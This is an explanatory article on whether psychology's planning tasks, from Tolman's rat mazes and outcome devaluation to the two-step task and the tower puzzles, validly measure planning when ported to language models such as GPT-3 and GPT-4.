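# Do animal and human planning tasks measure planning in language models?

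## What is a planning test meant to measure?

A planning test is a task in which a subject makes choices and an experimenter infers from them whether the subject works out in advance where its actions will lead. Psychologists have built such tasks for most of a century, first for rats in mazes and later for people at computer screens. In the 2020s, researchers began giving adapted versions, usually written out as text, to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These adapted versions are called ported tasks. Experimenters tend to interpret a language model's choices on them by the rules they developed for rats and people. Rats get hungry and cannot read, and most people arrive at the laboratory knowing nothing about the task. A language model differs from both, so it matters what a score must reflect to count as a measure of planning.

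### Three claims about planning

Planning means choosing an action by working out where it and later actions would lead, using knowledge of how the environment works. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines it as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and picking the one with the highest expected value. The computation needed to simulate every course of action grows quickly with the number of choices. A subject facing ten choices in a row, with three options each time, has 3^10, or 59,049, possible sequences to consider, so research on people is largely about how they manage while considering far fewer. Researchers can't observe planning directly. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the usual method as writing a computational model of how a planner would choose and checking how well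 it predicts what people do.

Someone who says that a rat "plans" its way through a maze could be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the rat reaches the food, which it could do by repeating a fixed sequence of turns. A stronger claim is that the rat adapts its choices as a planner would. For example, if its usual corridor is blocked, it takes the shortest open route on its first attempt. The strongest claim is that the rat computes the consequences of its options before it chooses. Adapting well is evidence of this computation but does not establish it, since the rat might find the right detour by following the smell of the food.

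Careful researchers distinguish planning behavior from the algorithm that produces it, even when studying people. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compares people's solutions to route problems with those of planning models and concludes only that people seem to adjust how far ahead they plan from one problem to the next. People might make the same adjustment using a different algorithm from the one in the models, and the experiment does not address which algorithm the brain uses.

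Neuroscientists also disagree about what computation planning involves. The obvious candidate is a search that steps through possible paths one at a time and compares them. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* proposes instead that a network of neurons settles on a whole sequence of actions from the goal and the constraints, weighing many possible futures in parallel. Planning may also occur at different times. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite evidence that people simulate outcomes at the moment of choice, when a reward arrives, and during rest between trials. A subject could therefore plan during a pause and later choose quickly from the stored result, and an experimenter who watched only the quick choice might mistake it for habit.

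### Model-based and model-free control

Most of these tasks try to draw a contrast that comes from reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how systems can learn to choose actions that bring reward. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes the four components of reinforcement learning: states, which are the situations a subject can be in; the actions available in each state; transitions, which are the states that follow from each action, perhaps only with some probability; and utilities, which are how much each state is worth to the subject. Utilities depend on what the subject currently needs. For example, water is worth more to a thirsty animal.

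Model-based control is choosing by computing the consequences of actions from a learned or given model of the environment. The computation starts from the current state, follows each available action to the states it could lead to, branches again from there, adds up the utilities along each path and selects the action that begins the best one. ("Model" here means a representation of the environment. It has nothing to do with the "model" in "language model", an accident of vocabulary that causes endless confusion in this literature.)

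In model-free control, a subject chooses actions by stored values learned from past reward, without computing the actions' consequences. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, by which an action that leads to reward becomes more likely in future. In the modern version, the subject updates its stored values at each step using a prediction error, which is the reward it just received, plus the reward it now expects from the state it has reached, minus the reward it expected a moment ago. A positive error raises the stored value and a negative one lowers it. Choosing then takes little computation, because the subject only has to look up the values. Dolan and Dayan describe this as memory taking the place of computation.

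Model-free control is also slow to adapt when the world changes. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then makes the food repulsive to it, away from the lever. Under model-based control, the rat should press less the next time it has access to the lever, because it can predict that pressing will lead to food it no longer wants. Under model-free control, the lever keeps its old high value until the rat presses it and experiences the new outcome. This difference is a behavioural signature, a pattern of choices that one kind of control should produce and another should not. Planning tests are mostly designed to produce such signatures.

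Dolan and Dayan treat model-based and model-free control as ends of a spectrum, and in the experiments they review, a mixture of the two often fits people's choices best. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that researchers also dispute the patterns of choice used to tell the two apart. Some argue that elaborate model-free learning can produce choices that look model-based, and others that a person who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can look model-free.

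### Construct validity

Psychologists often want to measure attributes they cannot observe directly. An employer can check applicants' scores on a test of manual skill against their later performance on the job, but there is no comparable standard for anxiety or planning. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic discussion of this problem. It defines a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume affects their test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability its users take it to measure and not something else.

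Their worked example shows what it takes to defend such a reading. In it, scores on a hypothetical test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because it might instead measure, say, academic ambition. The researcher then finds that scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. Confidence grows as more related predictions hold, including predictions of no relationship. If one fails, the test may measure something else, the theory of anxiety may be wrong, or the experiment may have been poor, and the failure alone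 does not show which.

Cronbach and Meehl also mention an early planning test, a maze designed by the psychologist Porteus. He found that patients who had undergone brain operations did worse on the maze but no worse on conventional verbal tests, and argued that the maze was the better measure of "planfulness". The finding shows that the maze depends on something the verbal tests don't measure. It is less clear that this is planning, since an operation could equally impair attention or patience, and a maze needs both.

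*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) divides the ways test scores can be misinterpreted into two kinds. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test covers too little of that ability. An arithmetic exam can have both problems. A pupil who multiplies fractions with ease will score close to zero if she cannot read the language of the exam, which Messick calls irrelevant difficulty. A pupil who saw the same exam with its answers last week can get a high mark from memory, which he calls irrelevant easiness. If the exam contains only single-digit sums, even a full mark earned without seeing the answers leaves most of arithmetic untested.

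Planning tests can have all of these problems. A long description of the maze may confuse a subject that can plan, and instructions that hint at the right strategy may let a subject succeed without being able to plan. A task with two steps and a handful of states gives little information about planning over twenty steps. What counts as irrelevant depends on how planning is defined, and Messick warns that this is often contentious. Under the definition above, planning includes knowing how the environment works but not parsing a written description of it, so a subject that never learned the layout of a maze has failed at something relevant.

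### From one population to another

The unreadable exam may still be an excellent measure of arithmetic for pupils who read the language. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick likewise locates validity in the meaning of the scores, which depends on the questions, who takes the test and the setting. He treats whether that meaning holds from one group to another as an empirical question.

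Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply the point to language models. Strap a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, they suggest, and it may well display a number, but nobody would pronounce the robot dead if the number were zero. Their formal requirement is measurement invariance. Written in terms of probabilities, it is

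P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability).

Subjects with the same level of the ability being tested should have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. If language models get extra points on a planning task because they recognise it, a model and a person of equal planning ability will tend to score differently, so their scores can't be used to compare how well they plan.

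Equal scores can also mislead, because a model and a person may reach them in different ways. Sühr and colleagues discuss personality questionnaires, on which some language models give much the same answer to every question. Because these questionnaires reverse-score some items, a constant answer can average out near the middle of the scale, where human averages often lie. The score then looks like a human personality but may come from a habit of repeating one answer. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises researchers not to assume that a model solves a task the way people do, and suggests comparing patterns of error, performance on new tasks and internal representations.

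Planning tasks, unlike questionnaires, are scored on the basis of a computational argument rather than norms from a sample of people. A controller that uses a map of the environment should choose differently from one that uses only stored values, whatever either is made of. This is the best reason for giving the tasks to language models, but the argument separates only the explanations that the task's designer had in mind. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants never saw the same map twice. This made model-free control, which relies on stored values, an unlikely explanation, because it would have needed long training on each map. That reasoning is sound for people who are new to the task, but a model trained on a large part of the internet may have already seen the maps. Researchers therefore have to check that the maps are new to the model, and to consider recall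 of a published answer as a possible explanation alongside habit and planning.

Tests designed for language models have the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles introducing language model benchmarks, or standard test sets, and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks with different capability labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often agreed with each other as closely as benchmarks that shared a label. The label "planning" is therefore weak evidence about what a task measures.

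### How a language model takes a test

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the training of such a model into two phases. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of books, articles and websites, and developers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. The network learns a great deal about the world in the process. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further so that the model follows instructions and gives answers people want. This often includes reinforcement learning, in which answers that human raters prefer, or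 that an automatic checker marks as correct, are rewarded and become more likely. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international report of that name, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

A language model has a long history of reward before it takes a planning test, but its weights normally stay fixed during the test. The experimenter sends a prompt containing the instructions and the first question, and the model returns an answer such as "left". In a task with many trials, a program then adds the outcome to the text and sends the whole transcript back with the next question. The model can still improve from trial to trial, which researchers call in-context learning, because its output depends on everything in the prompt. But whatever it learns about the maze or the rewards during the session depends on that transcript and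 is lost if the next session starts with an empty prompt, whereas a rat retains what it learned after the session ends.

When the program samples from the probabilities instead of always taking the most likely token, the same prompt can produce different choices, so experimenters often run a task many times. A hundred runs of one model are more like a hundred sessions with one rat than a sample of a hundred rats.

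Finally, a model may produce written reasoning, intermediate text that comes before its answer. Ye and colleagues note that asking a model to reason step by step can improve its performance on reasoning tasks. Many newer models do this without being asked. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes "reasoning" models as generating and comparing several outcomes before answering, which sounds much like the definition of planning. If an experimenter switches such reasoning off and demands a one-word reply, the network must do all its computing in the few passes that produce that word. The same model can thus take the same task under two very different conditions, and its score is hard to interpret unless the experimenters state which applied.

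## How do the original tasks tell planning from habit?

The planning tasks that researchers now give to language models began in a dispute about how rats learn. In the first half of the twentieth century, most psychologists explained learning by stimulus and response, with reward strengthening the connection between what an animal senses and what it does next. Dolan and Dayan recall that the favourite analogy was a telephone switchboard, which routes incoming signals to outgoing movements. Edward Tolman thought that rats learn something more like a map. Everyone agreed that rats make fewer errors in a maze with practice, so improvement could not settle the dispute. Tolman needed situations in which a rat with a map would behave differently from a rat with a set of strengthened responses.

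### Latent learning and shortcuts

*Tell me why*, an article on memory for events, describes an experiment in which Tolman and Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze. The first group found food at the end from the first day and got steadily faster. The second never found food and improved only a little. The third found no food for ten days, and on the eleventh day the experimenters put food at the end.

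Once there was food to find, on day 11, the rats in this last group caught up with the rats that had found food all along, and then ran even faster. If rats learned the correct turns only through reward, this group should have improved as slowly as beginners, because it had received almost no reward for ten days. The rats had apparently learned the layout while wandering about, but had no reason to show it until there was something to run for. Psychologists call this latent learning.

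The unfed days still offered some reward, because getting out of the maze is itself mildly rewarding. This probably explains why the rats that never found food improved at all. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored the maze until they reached the empty spot where food would later appear, while others only got used to confinement. The type of early exposure significantly affected how well the rats later learned.

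Latent learning is good evidence that rats learn how places connect without being fed for it, but it leaves open whether they use this knowledge to plan. Dolan and Dayan describe some indirect evidence that they do. Rats often hesitate at junctions and look back and forth, and the rats that do this more are better learners. The hesitation fades with practice, as expected if the rat is gradually replacing search with routine. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, abolishes the hesitation. Place cells in the hippocampus, which fire when a rat is at particular locations, also become active at choice points in a way consistent with exploring possible routes ahead.

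A more direct test is to block the familiar route and see where the rat goes. The best-known version is the sunburst maze, which Tolman and two colleagues described in 1946. Duvelle and Grieves reconstruct the procedure in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026). Rats learned to cross a platform and follow an elevated runway through several right-angled turns to a food box. A lamp behind the food was the only light in the room. After only five full trials, the experimenters removed the food box, blocked the runway and opened 18 straight paths that fanned out from the platform. Path 6 led almost exactly to where the food had been.

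Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) ran to the end of Path 6. The experimenters did not count the six leftmost paths, so random choice among the other twelve would have put about 8% of the rats on each. No rat had run along Path 6 for food before, so the rats that chose it were not repeating a rewarded response. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned where the food was and worked out the shortest way there.

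Textbooks have repeated this conclusion for decades, but the result has replicated poorly. Duvelle and Grieves gathered 13 published studies, including the original, with 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. Subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred paths next to the old route, and in 26% they had no preference. The original scoring was also generous, because when a rat chose one of the uncounted paths on the left, the experimenters let it choose again and counted the second choice. All the rats tried the blocked runway first, and they took about three and a half minutes on average to commit to a path.

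A rat could also find the shortcut without a map by heading for the lamp. Rats in the later experiments almost never did this, although people in virtual versions of the maze often did. Or the rat might keep a running total of its own movements, which would give it a straight line to the food but no knowledge of the layout. Four blind rats in one replication took the shortcut quite often, which fits this idea. But errors build up in a running total, so some rats should have ended up on the paths on either side of Path 6. Tolman's rats chose those paths less often than chance. None of the explanations fits the original result well, and nobody has reproduced the rats' strong preference for Path 6.

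In a shortcut test, taking the shortcut is evidence of inference only if the route is new to the animal, but a new apparatus tends to make rats explore or become anxious, and either can hide what they know. The psychologist Woodworth also pointed out that a rat on the platform could see that the food box had gone. A rat that thought about its options might reasonably stay where it was.

### Outcome devaluation

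Mazes give an experimenter little control over what the animal sees and smells, and animals may navigate using special abilities that they don't use for other tasks. Researchers therefore looked for a way to tell planning from habit without navigation. According to Dolan and Dayan, they settled on two criteria for calling an action goal-directed. The animal must act on knowledge of what the action leads to, and it must want that outcome when it acts. A habit meets neither criterion and corresponds to model-free control.

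The classic experiment is by Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. It had four stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received a second type of food that did not depend on pressing.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters gave half of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for. The other rats, the control group, acquired an aversion to the free food.
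3. The rats returned to the lever, but pressing no longer produced anything.
4. Finally, the experimenters let pressing produce food again, to check that the two aversions were equally strong.

In the third stage, the rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the control group. Both groups had recently learned to dislike a food from the experiment, so general illness or distrust of food can't explain the difference. It had to come from the rats' knowledge of which food the lever produced.

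The lever must produce nothing in the third stage, so that the rat can rely only on what it learned before. If the lever still delivered the food, a rat running entirely on habit would soon taste something disgusting and press less, and within a few minutes it would look just like a rat that had worked out the consequences in advance. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which the result depended on whether pressing delivered food. Rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as control rats while the levers produced nothing, and pressed less than the controls only in a later test, when pressing delivered pellets again. An experimenter who had run only the rewarded test would have concluded that the rats were acting on their goals.

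Many later experiments use two actions that earn two different foods, which lets each rat serve as its own comparison. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, the experimenters gave rats free access to one of the foods for an hour, so that they tired of it, and then offered both actions for ten minutes without reward. A rat that knows which action leads to which food should cut back mainly on the action that earned the food it has just eaten, whereas a rat that is merely full or sluggish should do less of both. The experimenters then let the rats eat both foods, to confirm that the hour of free access had reduced their appetite for that food. Researchers have adapted the design for people. In one experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe, people ate a food until they wanted no more of it and then, again with no food on offer, chose the action for that food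 less often.

Researchers have found different results on whether rats must taste a food again after it has been paired with illness before they will work less to get it. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that in the 1981 experiment the rats worked for sucrose pellets and repeatedly ate them before an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Later experiments paired sucrose with illness only once. In those by Balleine and Dickinson, the rats pressed less only if they could taste the sucrose again before the test and so discover that they no longer liked it. Rescorla found that rats pressed less even without tasting it again.

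Balleine and colleagues proposed that the answer depends on how close the action is to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, for example pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to earn sucrose. Lithium chloride made half of the rats ill immediately afterwards and the other half ill six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the sucrose. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats that had become ill immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first just as often. In a second experiment, rats that had tasted the sucrose again also performed the first action less often.

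This is evidence against treating every drop in responding as planning. A rat that followed the chain from the first action to the second and then to the sucrose should have cut back on both actions as soon as it disliked the sucrose. Balleine and colleagues attribute the drop in the second action to a Pavlovian process, in which cues closely associated with the food motivate the animal less. That could happen without the rat predicting the outcome of its action. The first action seems to depend on the value the rat has learned by tasting the sucrose, so it is probably the better measure of goal-directed choice.

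Devaluation is also a shallow test, because the rat usually needs to know only that one action leads to one food and that it no longer wants that food. Most of what people mean by planning involves following several steps, possibly with uncertain results. An experimenter can also devalue a given food only a few times before there is nothing left to test.

### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that addresses both problems. It has two stages, and the rewards keep changing, so each trial works like a small devaluation experiment. Seventeen adults completed 201 trials each in a brain scanner. On each trial they chose between two options marked with Tibetan characters. Their choice led to one of two coloured second-stage states, where they chose between two more options and either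 won money or did not.

Each first-stage option led to its usual second-stage state 70% of the time and to the other one 30% of the time, and these probabilities never changed. The chance of winning on each second-stage option drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, which gave people a reason to keep learning. In many later versions of the task, the first-stage options are spaceships and the second-stage states are planets where the traveller may find treasure. For example, ship X might usually fly to planet X and ship Y to planet Y.

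Under model-based control, the value of a ship is the average value of the planets it might reach, weighted by how likely it is to reach them:

Q(a) = Σ T(s′|a) V(s′), summed over the possible planets s′.

Here Q(a) is the value of choosing ship a, T(s′|a) is the probability that this ship flies to planet s′, and V(s′) is how much the traveller currently expects to gain there. If a planet offers a second choice, V(s′) is the value of the best option there.

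Suppose both planets are worth 0.4. Both ships are then worth 0.4 as well, and the traveller happens to choose ship X. It makes a rare trip to planet Y, where the traveller finds treasure. This raises the value of planet Y to 0.7. (A learner that moves its estimate halfway from 0.4 towards a reward of 1 would arrive at exactly this number.) The new values are:

Q(ship X) = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49

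Q(ship Y) = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61

Both ships have become more attractive, since either might fly to planet Y. But ship Y goes there more often, so a planner should switch to it, even though the treasure came on a trip with ship X. A model-free learner updates only the value of the ship it flew. With the same learning rate, ship X's value rises from 0.4 to 0.7, ship Y's remains at 0.4, and the learner stays with ship X.

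The other outcomes follow the same way. The table below assumes that the traveller took ship X and that finding nothing lowers the planet's value from 0.4 to 0.2.

| Trip on ship X | Result | Model-based value of ship X | Model-based value of ship Y | Planner | Model-free learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, to planet X | Treasure | 0.61 | 0.49 | Stays | Stays |
| Common, to planet X | Nothing | 0.26 | 0.34 | Switches | Switches |
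| Rare, to planet Y | Treasure | 0.49 | 0.61 | Switches | Stays |
| Rare, to planet Y | Nothing | 0.34 | 0.26 | Stays | Switches |

Only the rare trips separate the two kinds of control. Choices are noisy, so researchers look at how often a person repeats a choice after each type of trial. Model-free control is suggested if reward makes repetition more likely after any trip, and model-based control if reward makes it more likely after common trips but less likely after rare ones.

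Daw and colleagues found both patterns in the group as a whole, but individuals varied a great deal. The effect of reward was clear in 14 of the 17 people and the reversal in 10, with 7 showing both. They also fitted a model in which each person's choices depended on a weighted average of model-based and model-free values. The median weight was 39% on the model-based values and 61% on the model-free ones, so a score near the middle is normal.

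Before the experiment, Daw and colleagues told participants that each first-stage option led mainly to one of the second-stage states, but not which one, and that these probabilities would stay fixed. Participants also played 50 practice trials with different pictures. The experiment therefore shows how people choose when they already know the task's general structure and don't have to discover it.

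The amount of money people win on this task is a poor measure of their planning. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* presents simulations in which model-based planning performed no better than model-free learning. Researchers have to look at the pattern of staying and switching instead.

Rats can also learn a version of the task. *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning* (Miller, Botvinick and Brody, 2017) introduced it to get many planned choices from an animal in a single session, where devaluation yields only a few. As *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) describes, the rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports, which are holes in the wall of its box. One choice port opens a left outcome port 80% of the time and a right one 20% of the time, and the other does the opposite.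 A sound and then a light indicate which outcome port is open. The rat has no second choice to make and must enter that port, where it may receive water. One outcome port gives water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap without warning.

Miller and colleagues estimated a weight for how strongly each type of recent trial pushed a rat towards repeating its choice. To calculate a planning index, they added the weights for rewarded common trips and unrewarded rare trips, after which a planner should repeat its choice, and subtracted the weights for unrewarded common trips and rewarded rare trips. All 19 rats had large positive scores. Adding model-free learning to the researchers' model of the rats' choices did not improve its predictions, whereas model-free learning had a 61% weight in people.

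*The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* notes that rats may differ from people on the task because they receive much more training. Long practice may also teach an animal a routine that produces the planner's pattern without planning, so the difference does not establish that rats plan more than people do.

Miller and colleagues also show that the planning score depends on learning. When they briefly silenced the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the rats' choices changed. They could reproduce the change in their model by disrupting how it learned the values of the outcome ports, but not by disrupting how it used expected values to choose. In terms of the formula, silencing impaired the updating of V(s′) but not the step that combines V with T. An animal can therefore plan competently and still get a lower planning score because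 its value estimates are poor.

Revaluation is a cleaner kind of test, in which the experimenter changes one of the formula's two ingredients after learning and leaves the other alone. Suppose the traveller has learned that planet X is worth 0.8 and planet Y 0.2. With the same flight probabilities as before, ship X is worth 0.62 and ship Y 0.38. In reward revaluation, the experimenter puts the traveller directly on the planets, without the ships, and it learns that their values have swapped. In transition revaluation, the planets keep their values, but the traveller learns that ship X now usually flies to planet Y and ship Y to planet X. Either change makes ship X worth 0.38 and ship Y 0.62, so a planner should switch ships at its next choice.

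A purely model-free learner should fail both tests at first, because it has not yet taken either ship and received the new result. Running both tests is useful because a subject could pass one and fail the other. For example, a learner might store which planet it usually reaches after taking each ship, and combine this record with the latest values of the planets. It would adjust immediately when the treasure moved, but when the flight paths changed, it would keep using its old record until it had flown the new routes.

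### The Tower of London and the Tower of Hanoi

All the tasks so far require the subject to learn something before it can plan. The tower tasks, which clinicians and psychologists use with people, remove that requirement by putting everything in view. *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning* (Brancaccio, de Chiusole and colleagues, 2026) describes the original Tower of London. Three beads of different colours sit on three pegs that can hold one, two and three beads. The person sees a starting arrangement and a goal arrangement, and has to turn the first into the second by moving one bead at a time. A solution counts as correct if it uses the fewest possible moves.

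One of the problems that Brancaccio and colleagues analyse amounts to swapping the top beads on the left and centre pegs. It takes three moves: left to right, centre to left, then right to centre. The first move puts a bead on a peg that is not its final one, so someone who only moves beads to their final places will get stuck. Solving the problem in three moves looks like good evidence that the person anticipated the later moves.

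The Tower of Hanoi uses discs of different sizes, stacked on one of three pegs with the largest at the bottom. The person has to rebuild the stack on another peg by moving one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three discs need seven moves and five need 31. Searching through possible sequences for the shortest solution quickly gets harder as discs are added.

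The Tower of Hanoi can be solved without search. On every odd-numbered move, the solver shifts the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction and going round from the last peg to the first. On every even-numbered move, the solver makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disc. With the right starting direction, which depends on whether the number of discs is odd or even, this solves the puzzle in the fewest possible moves. Someone following the rule never has to think ahead. *Planning with Brain-inspired AI* (Arakawa, 2020) concludes that the tower puzzles are not proper planning tasks because they can be solved without search. The article also describes a simulated network of neurons that works through the Tower of Hanoi using an algorithm its designers wrote by hand.

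Arakawa applies this objection to both puzzles, but it has more force against the Tower of Hanoi. The rule above works for moving a complete stack from one peg to another, while the Tower of London's starting and goal positions vary from problem to problem. The Tower of London's weakness is its small size. Its beads have only 36 possible arrangements, which make 1,260 pairs of different start and goal positions. Few people would memorise the solutions, but a computer could easily store them all.

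Psychologists also disagree about what the Tower of London measures, even in people who have never seen it. Brancaccio and colleagues report that some researchers think it measures high-level control of thought, others a lower-level skill at carrying out procedures, and others the capacity to hold information in mind. Researchers may score it by counting correct solutions, timing the pause before the first move, or timing the moves themselves, and these scores may not measure the same ability.

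The pause before the first move is a sensible measure of planning time if people plan the whole sequence before they touch a bead. Brancaccio and colleagues compared a mathematical model of people who do this with a model of people who plan as they go along. The first model better fitted the solutions of people aged 14 and over, and the second model better fitted those of children aged 4 to 8. The opening pause therefore probably misses much of the planning that many young children do. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether the pause gets longer or shorter as children grow up. Either would be compatible with better planning, since an older child might think further ahead or think faster.

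### What the tasks assume about the subject

In each task, the experimenter rules out habit partly through the design and partly through what is already known about the subject. Tolman's argument about the shortcut would fail if his rats had run along Path 6 for food the week before. The amount of training must also be in the right range. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* summarises a long series of experiments in which rats responded to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training, so an experimenter who did not know how long a rat had trained could hardly interpret its presses. The table lists the assumptions behind the usual interpretation of each task.

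| Task | A naive subject | Learning by experience | A wanted outcome | A known amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent learning and shortcuts | The maze is new, and the subject has never used the shortcut. | The subject learns the layout by moving through it. | The subject is hungry enough to run for food. | The experimenter knows how often the subject has explored the maze and where it has found food. |
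| Outcome devaluation | The subject has no earlier history with the lever and its food. | The subject learns what the lever produces by pressing it, and learns separately that the food is now unpleasant. | The subject wants the food during training and no longer wants it at the test. | Training is long enough for the subject to learn the action but too short to make it a habit. |
| Two-step task and revaluation | The subject has no ready-made rule for when to stay and when to switch. | The subject learns the values, and at least some of the transitions, from its own trials. | Money or water matters to the subject on every trial. | The experimenter knows how much practice the subject has had, and whether it could have learned a routine that looks like planning. |
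| Tower of London and Tower of Hanoi | The subject knows neither a rule for solving the puzzle nor the answer to the problem. | The subject needs none, because the rules, the starting position and the goal are all given. | The subject cares about finishing in the fewest moves. | The subject has had too little practice to replace search with a memorised procedure. |

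## What have language models done on these tasks?

Researchers have given language models written versions of the two-step task, revaluation, maze shortcuts and the Tower of Hanoi. The best-known results date from 2022 to 2024 and concern models that newer ones have since overtaken. They are still useful because two research groups tested the same model, GPT-4, and reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether it plans.

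### The two-step task

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave the spaceship version of the two-step task to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The chances of a rare trip and of a reward followed those in the original experiment, but each ship's name showed which planet it usually flew to, which people in that experiment had to find out for themselves. After each trip, the model chose one of two aliens to trade with and received treasures or junk.

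Binz and Schulz ran 200 simulations of 20 rounds each. They always took the model's most likely answer, so the only randomness was in where the ships landed and what the aliens gave.

GPT-3 repeated its choice of ship less often after finding treasure on a rare trip (t = −6.16) and more often after finding junk on one (t = 2.33). This pattern is characteristic of a planner, although the effect of junk was much weaker than the effect of treasure. Each test seems to compare rare trips with common trips that ended the same way, because the two sample sizes add up to 3,800, the total number of chances to repeat a choice (19 in each run of 20 rounds).

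Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 used a "deliberate model-based approach". They found this hard to reconcile with its answers to three trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, because GPT-3 gave that answer every time. They also warned that its behaviour on the two-step task might change with the wording. In a famous logic puzzle about four cards, GPT-3 had picked the right cards, but it picked a wrong one when they listed the same cards in a different order.

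Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, gave the same kind of two-step task to 35 language models, along with six other psychology experiments. They measured what they call model-basedness with a regression that predicts whether the model takes the same ship again:

stay = b₀ + b₁ × reward + b₂ × common + b₃ × (reward × common)

Here "reward" and "common" record whether the last trip brought treasure and whether it went to the usual planet. The score is b₃, which should be near zero for a model-free learner and large for a planner. Coda-Forno and colleagues rescaled the scores so that a random chooser gets 0 and the average person gets 1.

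The commercial models that could do the task were at least as model-based as people, and GPT-4 was much more model-based than people. Across the 35 models, model-basedness rose with the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the network), but the amount of training text and the inclusion of computer code had no detectable effect. Two things weaken the finding about size. About two thirds of the models belonged to one family, Meta's LLaMA 2, which the statistical analysis tried to account for. OpenAI has also never disclosed the size of GPT-4, so the analysis used an outside estimate of 1,760 billion parameters.

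The human level on this task is modest. In the original experiment by Daw and colleagues, the median participant put only 39% of the weight on model-based values. The score also rises with consistency. In a linear version of the regression, with every variable coded as 0 or 1, a subject who followed the planner's rule on 70% of trials would have a b₃ of 0.8, and one who followed it on 95% would have a b₃ of 1.8. People get tired and lose track, whereas Coda-Forno and colleagues always took each model's most likely answer. Some of GPT-4's lead over people could therefore come from greater consistency.

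Coda-Forno and colleagues also suggest that a model's success at the task can indicate how model-based it is. This is slightly odd, because they note that planners and model-free learners collect the same amount of treasure on average. Perhaps the weaker models chose erratically, which would lower both their winnings and their b₃.

### Routes, shortcuts and revaluation

Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. CogEval is their procedure for testing a mental ability in language models by using several tasks, varying them systematically and repeating each one. They applied it to cognitive maps, adapting experiments in which people had learned from pictures or videos how a set of places or objects connects. They described the connections in words instead. Because the original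 experiments contained no text, they thought it unlikely that these questions were in the models' training data.

The simplest example has six rooms and a lobby. From the lobby, room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest holds $50. The model has to say which room it would enter from the lobby to make the most money, and the answer is room 2. Two follow-up questions test revaluation:

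- **Reward revaluation.** The text puts the reader in room 3, and from there in room 5, where the chest now holds $100.
- **Transition revaluation.** The chests stay the same, but room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5.

Either change makes room 1 the better choice. Both updates begin in the middle of the maze, so the model has to combine them with what it read earlier about the route in from the lobby.

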